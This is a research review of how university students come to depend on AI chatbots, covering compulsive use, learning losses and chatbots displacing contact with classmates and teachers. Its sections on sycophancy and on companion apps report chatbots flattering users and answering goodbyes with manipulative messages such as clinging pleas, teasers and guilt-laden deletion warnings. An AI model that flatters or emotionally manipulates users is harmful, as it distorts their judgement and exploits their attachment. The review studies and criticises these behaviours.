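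Students who enjoyed hard thinking less tended to get more relief from AI. Those who felt one standard deviation more relief used AI to avoid difficulty 0.45 standard deviations more four weeks later. Students who avoided difficulty this way also tended to have more problematic use, especially when stressed. One standard deviation more avoidance went with 0.45 standard deviations more problematic use among highly stressed students, compared with 0.15 among students with little stress.

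AI literacy seemed to weaken the link between avoidance and problematic use, but Kong and colleagues overstate the effect when they conclude that high literacy neutralised the risk. The link was 0.42 among students with low literacy and 0.18 among those with high literacy. They base their conclusion on 0.18 not being statistically distinguishable from zero, yet they counted a smaller link of 0.15, among students with little stress, as real.

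Students reported relief four weeks before they reported avoidance, but the researchers measured avoidance and problematic use in the same survey, so they could not show that avoidance came first. They also did not measure problematic use at the start, so they could not tell whether it had worsened. Some students may already have been unable to stop using the chatbot when the study began.

For *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students*, Liu, Gu and Shi (2026) surveyed 1,451 students at two Chinese universities in January, March and June 2026. Their results fit the cycle poorly. Students who felt more dependent on AI in January were no more anxious than others in June, and in March they were slightly less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings. General digital literacy made no difference to these links.

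One possible explanation is that the dependence scale also picked up students who were using AI to tackle difficult work. Liu and colleagues warn against treating perceived dependence as harmful in every case. Their results do not directly contradict those of Kong and colleagues, who asked about avoiding difficult tasks rather than about feelings. Liu and colleagues measured anxiety only in June, so they could not tell whether individual students had become more or less anxious since January.

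None of these studies followed the same students through the whole cycle. The best-supported part of the cycle is that students who are stressed, anxious or looking for escape tend to report more dependence, and there is some evidence that the distress comes first. Researchers have largely not tested whether relying on a chatbot then makes students less able to cope without it, and so more reliant still.

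### Three kinds of compulsive use

Surveys of ordinary students include few people with severe problems, so Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for such people on Reddit. For *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, they searched 14 forums for posts and comments about chatbot addiction written between the release of ChatGPT and April 2025, and kept 334 in which people described their own experience. They argue that chatbots are hard to resist because users can get exactly what they want with very little effort, as if from a genie.

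The researchers assigned 224 of the accounts to three types:

| Type | What users describe | Accounts | Features linked to it | What seemed to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escapist roleplay | Immersion in invented worlds and characters, often at the expense of real life | 125 | Customisable characters and plots, several chats at once | Writing, drawing, gaming, roleplay without AI, other hobbies |
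| Pseudosocial companion | Attachment to the chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist | 86 | Constant agreement, emotional appeals as if from a person | Seeing old friends and making new ones |
| Epistemic rabbit hole | Endless questions that crowd out work and other responsibilities | 13 | Instant answers | Too few accounts to tell |

Of the 334 accounts, 197 mentioned symptoms. Among these, 55% described preoccupation with the chatbot, 32% conflict with work or other parts of life, 23% relapse after trying to cut down, and 19% withdrawal. Preoccupation was more common in roleplay (66%) than in companionship (47%), while difficulty managing emotions was more common in companionship (36%) than in roleplay (17%). One person wrote that doing anything other than chatting made their chest hurt. Two people who were trying to stop dreamed that they had relapsed.

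Shen and colleagues did not find tolerance in its usual sense. People more often described broadening their use of chatbots, such as by opening several conversations or seeking new kinds of support. This is another reason to doubt questionnaires that count growing hours as a sign of addiction.

People often began roleplaying for pleasure or escape. Some wanted to talk to a favourite television character, and 22 accounts mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, which is excessive fantasising that interferes with daily life. Chatbots made the fantasies more vivid because the characters could reply. Loneliness, which appeared in 23 accounts, was more common among people attached to a companion chatbot. One person had moved away and lost touch with people for years before finding that a chatbot's replies made them feel loved.

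The rabbit-hole type is closest to ordinary student use. People in this group kept asking questions long after it had stopped being useful, while telling themselves they were being productive. One noticed brain fog and headaches and blamed the chatbot for destroying their attention span. But with only 13 accounts, the type needs further research before it can be treated as an established pattern.

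The researchers searched for posts using words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", so the sample consists of people who already believed they had a problem. It cannot show how common compulsive use is, or which type is most common among students. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, few of the young Americans who called themselves dependent used chatbots for companionship. Roleplay and romance may dominate on Reddit because people with those problems are more likely to look for others like themselves online.

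The accounts matter to the dispute over addiction because people describe neglected schoolwork, lost interests and repeated failures to stop. But nobody examined these people or checked their stories, so Shen and colleagues claim too much when they present the accounts as proof of a distinct addiction.

### What people found helpful

In 79 of the Reddit entries, people described something they had tried and whether it had worked. The most common approach was to cut down or stop, often by deleting the app or account. Of the 28 people who tried this, 13 found it helpful and 15 did not. One had deleted their ChatGPT account several times but still could not stop using it.

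Replacing the chatbot with something similar seemed to work better. In 18 of 19 entries about substitutes, people said the substitutes had helped. Shen and colleagues think they suit roleplay in particular. Some people wrote their own stories or joined fan communities. One suggested taking up whatever the characters did, so someone who had roleplayed with chefs might learn to cook.

Spending more time with other people helped all four people attached to a companion chatbot who mentioned it, but none of the three roleplayers. This makes sense if companion chatbots meet a need for company and roleplay meets a need for stories. But seven people are far too few to be sure, and those who managed to see friends more may have been less severely affected to begin with. The accounts also cover only what people chose to report, so it would take a controlled trial to find out whether any of these strategies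 works.

### Chatbots that agree too much

Many people on Reddit blamed the chatbot's design as well as their own circumstances. In UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), Dongwook Yoon, the senior researcher on the Reddit study, says that some companies make deliberate design decisions that keep people online regardless of their health or safety. Users' posts cannot show what a company intended, but other researchers have tested some features directly.

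The best-studied feature is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) began by giving 11 language models requests for advice. The models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of these cases.

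The researchers then ran two randomized experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people read about an imaginary conflict and an AI's response to it. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. In both, people who received agreement rated the responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. Among those who discussed a real conflict, agreement also made people more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends.

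Cheng and colleagues assigned people to the chatbots at random, so they can say that agreement caused these differences. But they asked people whether they would come back after just one conversation with the chatbot, and did not follow anyone to see whether they returned or found it hard to stop, despite the word "dependence" in the paper's title.

Companies may also find it difficult to make their chatbots less agreeable. Developers often train models on users' ratings, and if users rate agreeable answers more highly, training will push the model towards agreement. A company that makes its chatbot more critical also risks losing users to a competitor whose chatbot gives kinder feedback on their essays.

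### Memory and follow-up prompts

Some chatbots can store details from earlier conversations, so a student does not have to explain their course, flatmates or last argument again. This is convenient, but it also makes it harder to switch to another chatbot or stop. Shen and colleagues suggest that memory makes users feel more understood and so encourages them to continue. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it. An experiment could do so by switching memory on for some users and off for others.

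There is more evidence on follow-up prompts, in which a chatbot ends its message with a question, an offer or a hint of more to come. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested one such hint alongside several messages that discourage leaving. The 1,161 participants, American adults with an average age of 42, each chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then had to send a goodbye. The chatbot replied with one of six messages, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

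| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average time spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.2 | 16 seconds |
| A hint that there is "one more thing" to say | 3.6 | 98 seconds |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 seconds |
| A demand for an answer | 1.5 | 55 seconds |
| A complaint that the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 seconds |
| A plea that the chatbot needs the user | 0.9 | 42 seconds |

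The hint worked best because people wanted to know what came next. The more forceful messages sometimes angered people, who then stayed to object. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time in any group. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and many remained polite even then.

General-purpose chatbots often end an answer by offering to do something else, such as turn notes into a quiz. These offers resemble the successful hint, but that hint was a teaser that came after a goodbye. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether offers of more help at the end of an answer keep students studying with a chatbot for longer than they meant to.

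### Messages that discourage leaving

De Freitas and colleagues took the messages in their experiment from real products. They had an AI model pose as a user on six companion apps, exchange four messages with a chatbot and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies were manipulative: 14% on Chai, 27% on Character.AI, 31% on Replika, 57% on Talkie and 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

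These tactics can only work on people who say goodbye, because someone who just closes the app never sees the message. In real conversations from two chatbot services, users said goodbye in 12% of conversations on one service and 23% on the other, though they did so more often in long conversations.

People who tried to delete their Character.AI accounts faced another obstacle, a pop-up warning that they would lose everything, including "the love that we shared" and "the memories we have together". One Reddit user found this manipulative and worried about its effect on children.

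Keeping someone in a chat for another minute does not make them dependent, and the tactics can backfire. In a further experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, manipulative replies to a goodbye made people more likely to say they would stop using the app or criticise it to others, especially when the replies were needy or coercive. The audit and experiments concerned companion chatbots, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a student closes ChatGPT after finishing an essay.

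### What companies have changed

Companies have begun to respond. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it had withdrawn a ChatGPT update for being too flattering, and in August 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would suggest breaks during long sessions. Karen Shen, who led the Reddit study, told UBC that recent safeguards against emotional reliance are an improvement but not enough, because many other features and personal circumstances also contribute. She and her colleagues want companies to watch for sharp increases in the time users spend and to remind them during chats that they are not talking to a human.

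Some changes would be simple. The sixth app in the audit, a wellbeing companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes.

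## Whether reliance leaves students less able to work alone

A student can come to need a chatbot without craving or even enjoying it, because she never learned to do the work herself. Suppose she has one write the code for her first regression assignment. She gets no practice writing it herself, but she can follow every line, so she thinks she has learned how. When the next assignment builds on the first, she gets stuck, decides she is bad at statistics and has the chatbot do that one too.

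*From Substitution to Scaffolding* (2026) describes a similar cycle, in which students who skip the effort overestimate what they have learned and come to trust AI too much. Easy access may speed up this cycle. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked for AI help more often when it was easier to get. Those who asked did worse once they had to work alone, though some may have asked because they found the puzzles harder to begin with.

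### Scores with the chatbot and without it

The best-known experiment took place in mathematics classes at a Turkish high school. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, had nearly a thousand students practise with ordinary GPT-4, with a version set up as a tutor, or with no AI. The tutor gave teacher-designed hints instead of direct answers. All the students then took an exam without AI. In the table, 100 is the average score of the group that practised without AI.

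| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 148 | 83 |
| GPT-4 as a tutor | 227 | about 100 |

Students had GPT-4's help during practice, so only the exam measured what they could do alone. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would overestimate how much ordinary GPT-4 had helped. The students seem to have missed the difference too, since Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that those who used AI were too optimistic about their learning.

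Finished work doesn't always show how skilled a person is. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, points out that two programmers can produce identical work with AI and still differ in what they have learned.

The 17% loss on the exam is about five marks out of 100. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, convert it to 0.19 standard deviations. The percentage looks large because the exam was hard, and the group without AI averaged only about 31 marks.

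### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers, most of them aged 25 to 35. They did the research at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The programmers all used Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks, and half had an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

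According to InfoQ (2026), the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

They also watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

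| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
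| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who had the assistant write everything finished only two and a half minutes faster than those who asked it about concepts, and scored 26 points lower. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious about Trio.

### Giving up sooner

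Students may also lose the habit of persisting with hard problems. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave paid American adults a series of fraction problems. Some could use GPT-5, which already had the solutions, so they could get an answer by typing "answer?". After 12 problems, the researchers removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more.

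People who had lost access to the AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while those who had never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%. However, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Weak participants could meet this threshold with GPT-5's answers, so more of them may have remained in the AI group.

Liu and colleagues corrected this in a second experiment by screening people with a short test before anyone had access to AI. Among the 585 participants they kept, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71% against 77%). The AI group still skipped slightly more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants also had little reason to persist because their pay did not depend on their answers, whereas students working towards a degree have more at stake.

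In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly used AI to get answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. The 37 people who had access to the AI but said they had not used it solved 89%, well above the 77% in the group that never had access. Since neither of these groups had relied on AI, the difference between them probably reflects the kind of person who turns down help, or chance. People who ask for hints may likewise differ from those who ask for answers, which makes it harder to tell whether asking for hints led to the better results.

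### Experiments with university students

Contractor and Reyes found that AI helped students learn. In spring 2025 they gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students in half the rooms were allowed to use AI and had ChatGPT open on every computer, while those in the other half were banned from using it. Students then took a test, and returned about a week later for another test and essay, all without AI.

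Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later, the others averaged 50% and the gap was 3.9 points, although this gap is less certain. Both groups had studied for about the same time, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching.

Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating, because students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules on the first test. When Contractor and Reyes left out students who admitted doing so, the gain fell from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later.

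A bigger limitation is that the experiment fixed the study time. At home, a student can have a chatbot finish an essay quickly and then stop studying. A study of 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils suggests that study time matters. According to the news site PPC Land, AI raised their homework scores by 18% and cut their homework time by about a third, while their closed-book exam scores fell by 20%. Contractor and Reyes add that the loss was concentrated among the pupils who finished fastest. Pupils who used AI did just as well in exams as non-users if they spent as long on their homework. The pupils chose for themselves whether to use AI, so the study is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment.

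Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026), in *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, found no overall effect of AI on learning. They gave 572 students at the University of Nottingham a short Esperanto lesson and about 20 minutes of practice. Students with AI attempted fewer practice questions but did about as well as the others on the exam, which they took without AI. Those who pasted questions into the chatbot got through more practice questions but did worse on the exam.

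Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other randomized trials that compared students with and without AI on tests taken alone. On average, AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations, with a likely range of 0.08 to 0.29. Many of the trials used specially designed tutors or lasted only an hour or two, so the average is weak evidence about the effects of using an ordinary chatbot for years. It is still evidence against the idea that studying with AI always leaves students less capable.

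### Asking for explanations or for answers

The results differ partly because students use chatbots in different ways. Contractor and Reyes read their students' ChatGPT conversations and found that 61% of users worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations. Another 9% had it do the work for them, and 27% did both.

Students who had ChatGPT do the work submitted essays that scored 1.5 standard deviations above the average of the group without AI. On a test a week later, writing alone, they scored slightly below that average. Students who had used ChatGPT for explanations showed no such drop and remained somewhat ahead. Only six or seven students had ChatGPT do the work, but the pattern fits the results from Trio and Esperanto.

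Across these studies, students tend to keep what they learn when they ask the chatbot for explanations or hints and do the task themselves. They tend to do worse without the chatbot when they have used it to get finished answers, fix every error, or finish early. How often they use it seems to matter less, so a student who asks ten questions about a proof may learn more than one who asks once for the whole proof.

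In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) tested whether how students use a chatbot causes the difference. The study took place in an econometrics course in Chile, with a chatbot built from the course's materials. Before the midterm, a random third of the students received messages encouraging them to use it. These students were more likely to use the chatbot, but their marks were no better.

Before the final exam, Gallegos drew new groups and sent half of the students three emails on how to use the chatbot as a tutor. The emails suggested asking it for step-by-step reasoning and practice questions, and checking its answers. Students who were sent the emails scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than the rest and were 12 percentage points more likely to pass. They did better on questions that required written reasoning, but there was no detectable difference on multiple-choice questions.

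Advice does not always work, however. Franco and colleagues also gave some students brief written guidance on using AI to learn. Contractor and Reyes report that those students pasted fewer questions but did no better on the exam. Students in Chile may have been more likely to follow the advice because it was tied to a particular course and an exam they needed to pass.

### Tutors that withhold answers

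Companies and universities can also build the limits into the chatbot, as with the tutor in the Turkish experiment. However, *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions that preventing lower exam scores is not the same as raising them.

Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) describes an experiment in which 275 programming students worked on an exercise with no AI, with ChatGPT, or with Iris, a tutor that gives hints but no full solutions. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the group without AI, but neither learned more.

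The university warns that ChatGPT leads students into a "comfort trap", in which smooth progress hides weaker learning. Its experiment offers little support for this, because students who used ChatGPT learned about as much as the others. Iris's one advantage was being the only option tested that increased students' motivation.

Some AI tutors have improved students' learning. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* describes a trial in which physics undergraduates learned more in the short term from a carefully designed AI tutor than in active-learning classes. Contractor and Reyes summarize another trial, in which undergraduates reviewed engineering material with an AI assistant. Those who followed a structured sequence of prompts scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than students who had only lecture slides, while those who used the assistant freely gained almost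 nothing.

More restriction is not always better. In a Berlin experiment with 334 students, also summarized by Contractor and Reyes, an AI economics tutor raised exam scores by 0.34 standard deviations when students could use it from the start. When they had to read alone for ten minutes first, the gain was only 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. Explanations may be most useful when a student first gets confused.

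### Whether confidence falls too

The cycle also requires students to lose confidence, and the evidence that they do is mostly self-reported. In *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), five students on an introductory programming course described confidence that seemed to depend on having AI. One said that without it, "I would probably fail the class." Another used AI sparingly because heavy use might make them less confident. In *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts* (2026), 270 participants described taking less initiative and relying more on AI, and many worried that this had spread beyond individual tasks. Some of the young Americans who told Milton and colleagues that their abilities were fading also described losing confidence.

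Low confidence may also precede dependence on a chatbot. *From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness* (2025) reports that vocational students with less confidence in their abilities were especially likely to become dependent on a study chatbot, and that using it did not improve their performance.

The experiments provide little evidence that using AI for a short period lowers students' confidence. At Middlebury, students with AI felt about as effective as those without it and rated their own knowledge about the same. In Turkey, students who had used AI were overconfident. Confidence could still fall later, when a student who thought she understood the material fails an exam. Researchers could test this by giving students an exam without the chatbot, then returning it and checking whether those who did worst have it do more of the next assignment.

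## How chatbots take the place of classmates and teachers

A student who learns well with a chatbot may still meet fewer people because of it. Suppose her program won't run at ten in the evening, two days before a deadline. A few years ago, she might have messaged someone from her lab group and arranged to look at it together the next morning. Now she pastes the error into ChatGPT and has the program working five minutes later, so she and her classmate miss a chance to get to know each other.

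A student who uses a chatbot only to finish a task, not for company, may still miss out on contact with classmates and teachers. This is displacement through instrumental use. She is unlikely to notice the loss, because the friendships she might have made never formed. But the chatbot displaces contact only if she would otherwise have asked a person, rather than searched the web or given up.

When chatbots first spread, they probably replaced more web searches than conversations with classmates and teachers. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Computing Students' Help-Seeking Preferences* (2024), 70% of computing students searched online for help at least daily, while 32% turned to friends that often. About 60% consulted teaching assistants once a month or less. By the time of *The Evolving Usage of GenAI by Computing Students* (2024), students used chatbots almost as much as web search,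 but they relied on peers and instructors only slightly less than before.

### The argument about lost networks

Julia Freeland Fisher, director of education at the Clayton Christensen Institute, a US think tank, argues that small losses of contact add up. In *The Paradox of Help in the AI Age* (2025), she describes a person's network as a set of rings, with strong ties (close friends and family) in the middle and weak ties, such as a lecturer or someone from last year's seminar, in the outer rings.

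Companion chatbots may threaten students' closest relationships, but Freeland Fisher expects tools such as ChatGPT to shrink students' networks starting with acquaintances. Such tools are unlikely to replace a best friend, but they can easily be quicker and more patient than an acquaintance who has no particular reason to help.

Weak ties bring people news and opportunities that their close friends don't have. Freeland Fisher cites research showing that people are more likely to get a job through weak ties than strong ones, and an estimate that half of jobs and internships come through personal connections. A student who takes every question to a chatbot might therefore hand in better coursework but have nobody to ask about a job.

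An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review describes Kiara, a student whose coach, Calvin, worked for a non-profit that supports first-generation students. Calvin later moved to the bank Morgan Stanley and helped Kiara get a job there. A chatbot could have given Kiara similar advice about applications, but it could not have introduced her to a colleague.

The Markup's *AI is helping students be more independent* (2025) describes what students can miss when they ask a chatbot everyday questions about college. Jean Rhodes, a psychologist who studies how students seek help, gives the example of a student who wants to change their major. A chatbot might send the student to the registrar's office, while an adviser might ask why and learn that the student is struggling.

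The sociologist Daniel Chambliss, also interviewed by The Markup, found in earlier research that a successful time at college depended on two or three close friends and one or two trusted adults. If so, a student who already has these relationships could skip many office hours without much harm. A first-year student who has yet to form them has more to lose by not asking people for help, because she cannot know which acquaintance will become important to her.

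Freeland Fisher is making a forecast. She cites evidence that weak ties are valuable, but no study that has followed heavy chatbot users to see whether they graduate with fewer contacts or worse jobs. She also does not think the loss is inevitable. In *Will the rise of AI spell the demise of social capital?* (2023), she suggests that schools measure whether students' networks are growing, and describes an AI tool that helps colleges find alumni to answer students' questions.

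### What students say has changed

The most detailed student accounts come from Hou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*. Between June and October 2024, they interviewed 17 computing undergraduates at seven North American research universities. Eight of the students used AI daily, seven used it sporadically and two avoided it.

Thirteen of the 17 students described asking a classmate for help and getting ChatGPT's answer, or giving a classmate ChatGPT's answer themselves. One student put friends' questions into ChatGPT and passed on the replies. The friends were grateful, but the student felt, "I did nothing." A student who had never used AI still received AI-written code whenever she asked friends for a hint. Another said that anyone who admits to struggling now hears, "Oh, just ChatGPT that instead."

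These accounts add to Freeland Fisher's argument by showing that a student who never uses a chatbot can lose contact with others because they use one. She can still ask her classmates for help, but they no longer work through the problem with her.

Eleven students noticed effects on their learning community, such as greater isolation. One said that each class used to have a lively group on Discord, a chat service, where people asked about labs and homework. The groups still existed, but hardly anyone posted in them. A board member of a computing honour society saw less contact between new and experienced students. Another student missed the camaraderie of suffering through an assignment with friends, but said that once ChatGPT had solved a problem, there was usually no reason to ask them.

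Some students preferred asking a chatbot to asking classmates or teachers. One no longer had to interpret a busy person's tone or be polite. Another spent less time stuck and more time on the programming he enjoyed.

Hou and colleagues describe the changes as anecdotal and call for studies to confirm them. The sample was small, and computing students may be unusual because chatbots are so good at their coursework. The interviewers asked directly about changes in social life, which may have encouraged students to look for some. One student said that his peers had become less social but that he had changed "only a little bit". Students may overestimate how much others have changed, as they may also do with cheating. The older students were comparing 2024 with years when the pandemic had moved much of university life online, so some Discord groups may have gone quiet because people were back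 on campus.

The University of Pittsburgh's focus groups covered a wider range of subjects. In March and April 2025, Vee, Manning and colleagues (2026) spoke with 95 undergraduates on four campuses. Elise Silva, one of the researchers, reported in The Conversation's *University students feel 'anxious, confused and distrustful' about AI in the classroom* that most students started projects without AI and turned to it when they were short of time, stuck, or faced with what they saw as busy work. Some used it instead of a professor, tutor or teaching assistant. One liked being able to ask endless questions because "it's not going to judge you."

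The groups also described losing trust in classmates. Some students had asked a classmate for help and found that the classmate had used ChatGPT and hadn't learned the material. Others saw AI use as a warning sign in group projects, and one political science student ended up checking a partner's work as well as doing their own. Some students avoided their peers. Chatbot use made classmates seem less worth asking for help, even when students hadn't taken their own questions to a chatbot.

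*To Police or to Guide* (Gu, Santo and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 13 computing instructors at nine US institutions. Some said that policing AI use took extra work and damaged their relationships with students. Students who fear being accused of cheating have another reason to avoid office hours, even if they don't use chatbots.

The Pittsburgh researchers recruited volunteers through advertisements and class visits, and paid them $25 each. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to volunteer, and one person's complaint in a group can prompt more complaints. In *Connecting with Students in AI-Inflected Learning Environments* (2025), Silva contrasts these conversations about feelings and relationships with a large-scale survey. The conversations show how AI can strain relationships between students, but not how many students it has affected or whether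 they now see less of each other.

### Fewer posts and fewer visits

Course records can show whether students ask for help less often, without relying on anyone's memory. Ellis, Farghally and colleagues (2026), in *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)*, published counts from a large programming course at Virginia Tech. Dividing them by enrolment gives these rates:

| Semester | Forum posts per student | Office-hours visits per student |
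|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 1.9 | Not available |
| Autumn 2023 | 2.0 | Not available |
| Spring 2024 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Autumn 2024 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Spring 2025 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Autumn 2025 | 0.8 | 3.1 |

Forum posts fell by more than half in two years, and visits to office hours fell by almost half between the spring of 2024 and the spring of 2025. The course did not officially allow chatbots until autumn 2025, when visits rose. But students also had to come to office hours that semester to look through their marked tests, which may explain the rise better than the new AI policy.

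There were similar falls in other courses. *A Tutorial on Teaching Data Analytics with Generative AI* (2024) reports that visits dropped for one instructor, from about six a week in 2022 to about three a quarter in 2023. The instructor had also stopped hiring tutors so students would practise asking ChatGPT. *Oversight in Action* (2024) reports that students in a large computing course at the University of California, Berkeley, posted less on the forum and finished homework faster after the course introduced its own AI assistant.

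The decision not to hire tutors suggests how displacement could reinforce itself. If fewer students come for tutoring, a department has less reason to pay for tutors. With fewer tutors, even students who would rather ask a person may end up asking a chatbot.

None of these courses had a comparison group, and Ellis and colleagues say they cannot attribute the changes at Virginia Tech to any one cause. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) did use a comparison group. It compared 26 forums that offer practical advice, on subjects such as law and computer problems, with 90 hobby forums, counting posts over the same six calendar months before and after ChatGPT's launch. Relative to the hobby forums, posts to the advice forums rose by about 5%, and the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts had not increased enough to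 hide even the smallest fall that earlier research had reported for Reddit.

Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. They often found "effects" as large as those other researchers had blamed on ChatGPT, because some kinds of forum were already growing or shrinking. For example, posts to forums for idle curiosity fell by 18% after the launch, but they had been falling at that rate for years. Part of the fall at Virginia Tech could likewise be an older trend. Still, asking strangers on Reddit is different from asking a classmate, and the main comparison covers only the first months of ChatGPT, when far fewer people used it.

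*When artificial intelligence substitutes humans in higher education* (Crawford and colleagues, 2024) also found no significant direct link between heavier AI use and students reporting less support from friends and family. The 387 students answered the survey when ChatGPT had been public for less than nine months. They reported the number and length of their weekly AI conversations.

Students who felt supported by ChatGPT, however, tended to feel less supported by people and to be lonelier. Crawford and colleagues suspect that AI may be taking the place of human support, but acknowledge that they cannot tell which came first, since students without friends may value a chatbot's help more. The researchers surveyed a convenience sample only once, and their three-item measure of AI use was weak, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.60. A few months of ChatGPT may also have been too short a time for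 friendships to fade.

### Two weeks without AI

A randomized experiment provides much better evidence that everyday AI use reduces contact with other people. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 American ChatGPT users through Prolific, not specifically students, and paid them to stop using AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 to stop for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. The experiment tested the effect of losing a tool that people use mainly for getting things done, whereas trials of chatbots as company test whether talking to one comforts lonely people.

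The participants had used ChatGPT for at least a month and spent at least 15 minutes a day on it. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked each participant's ChatGPT account for new messages, including those sent from a phone.

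Everyone answered surveys before and during the two weeks, and short daily questions about whom they had seen and what they had done. The table shows how much more the 14-day group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference in the 14-day group | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | 0.10 lower | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks after the end | 0.16 lower | Yes |
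| Frequency of in-person contact | 0.18 higher | Yes |
| Number of people they interacted with each day | 0.15 higher | Yes |
| Feeling of social support | 0.10 higher | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | 0.14 higher | No |
| Daily time spent socialising | 0.13 higher | No |
| Daily time spent working | 0.05 lower | No |
| Mood and general wellbeing | No clear difference | No |

The gaps in time spent socialising and in the number of people participants saw each day were not significant on average, but both grew over the two weeks. Participants may have needed time to find someone else to ask, or to get back into the habit of asking people.

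The effect on loneliness was small. To see how small, imagine picking one person at random from each group. Assume that loneliness follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and that the two averages differ by 0.10 standard deviations. The gap between two randomly chosen people has a standard deviation √2 times as large as that of individual scores, or about 1.41. The calculation is therefore:

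0.10 ÷ 1.41 ≈ 0.07

The person who gave up AI for two weeks would be the less lonely of the pair about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if giving it up had no effect. For the later difference of 0.16 standard deviations, the figure is about 55%.

The average effect was small, but giving up AI reduced loneliness more among participants who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. The time participants usually spent on AI each day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, so going without it changes more of their day. If so, a student's hours with a chatbot would be a poor measure of how much contact with other people it has displaced. But the researchers could not randomly assign people to have older accounts, and early adopters may differ from newer users in other ways, such as their jobs or how easily they make friends.

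### How far the experiment can be trusted

Participants knew which group they were in, and they reported their own loneliness. Those who gave up AI for two weeks and were repeatedly asked about seeing people may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and shaped their answers to fit. People in the 14-day group could also earn $80 for going without AI, compared with $5.71 in the other group. However, their mood did not improve. If they had only wanted to make life without AI sound good, they would probably have reported feeling happier too.

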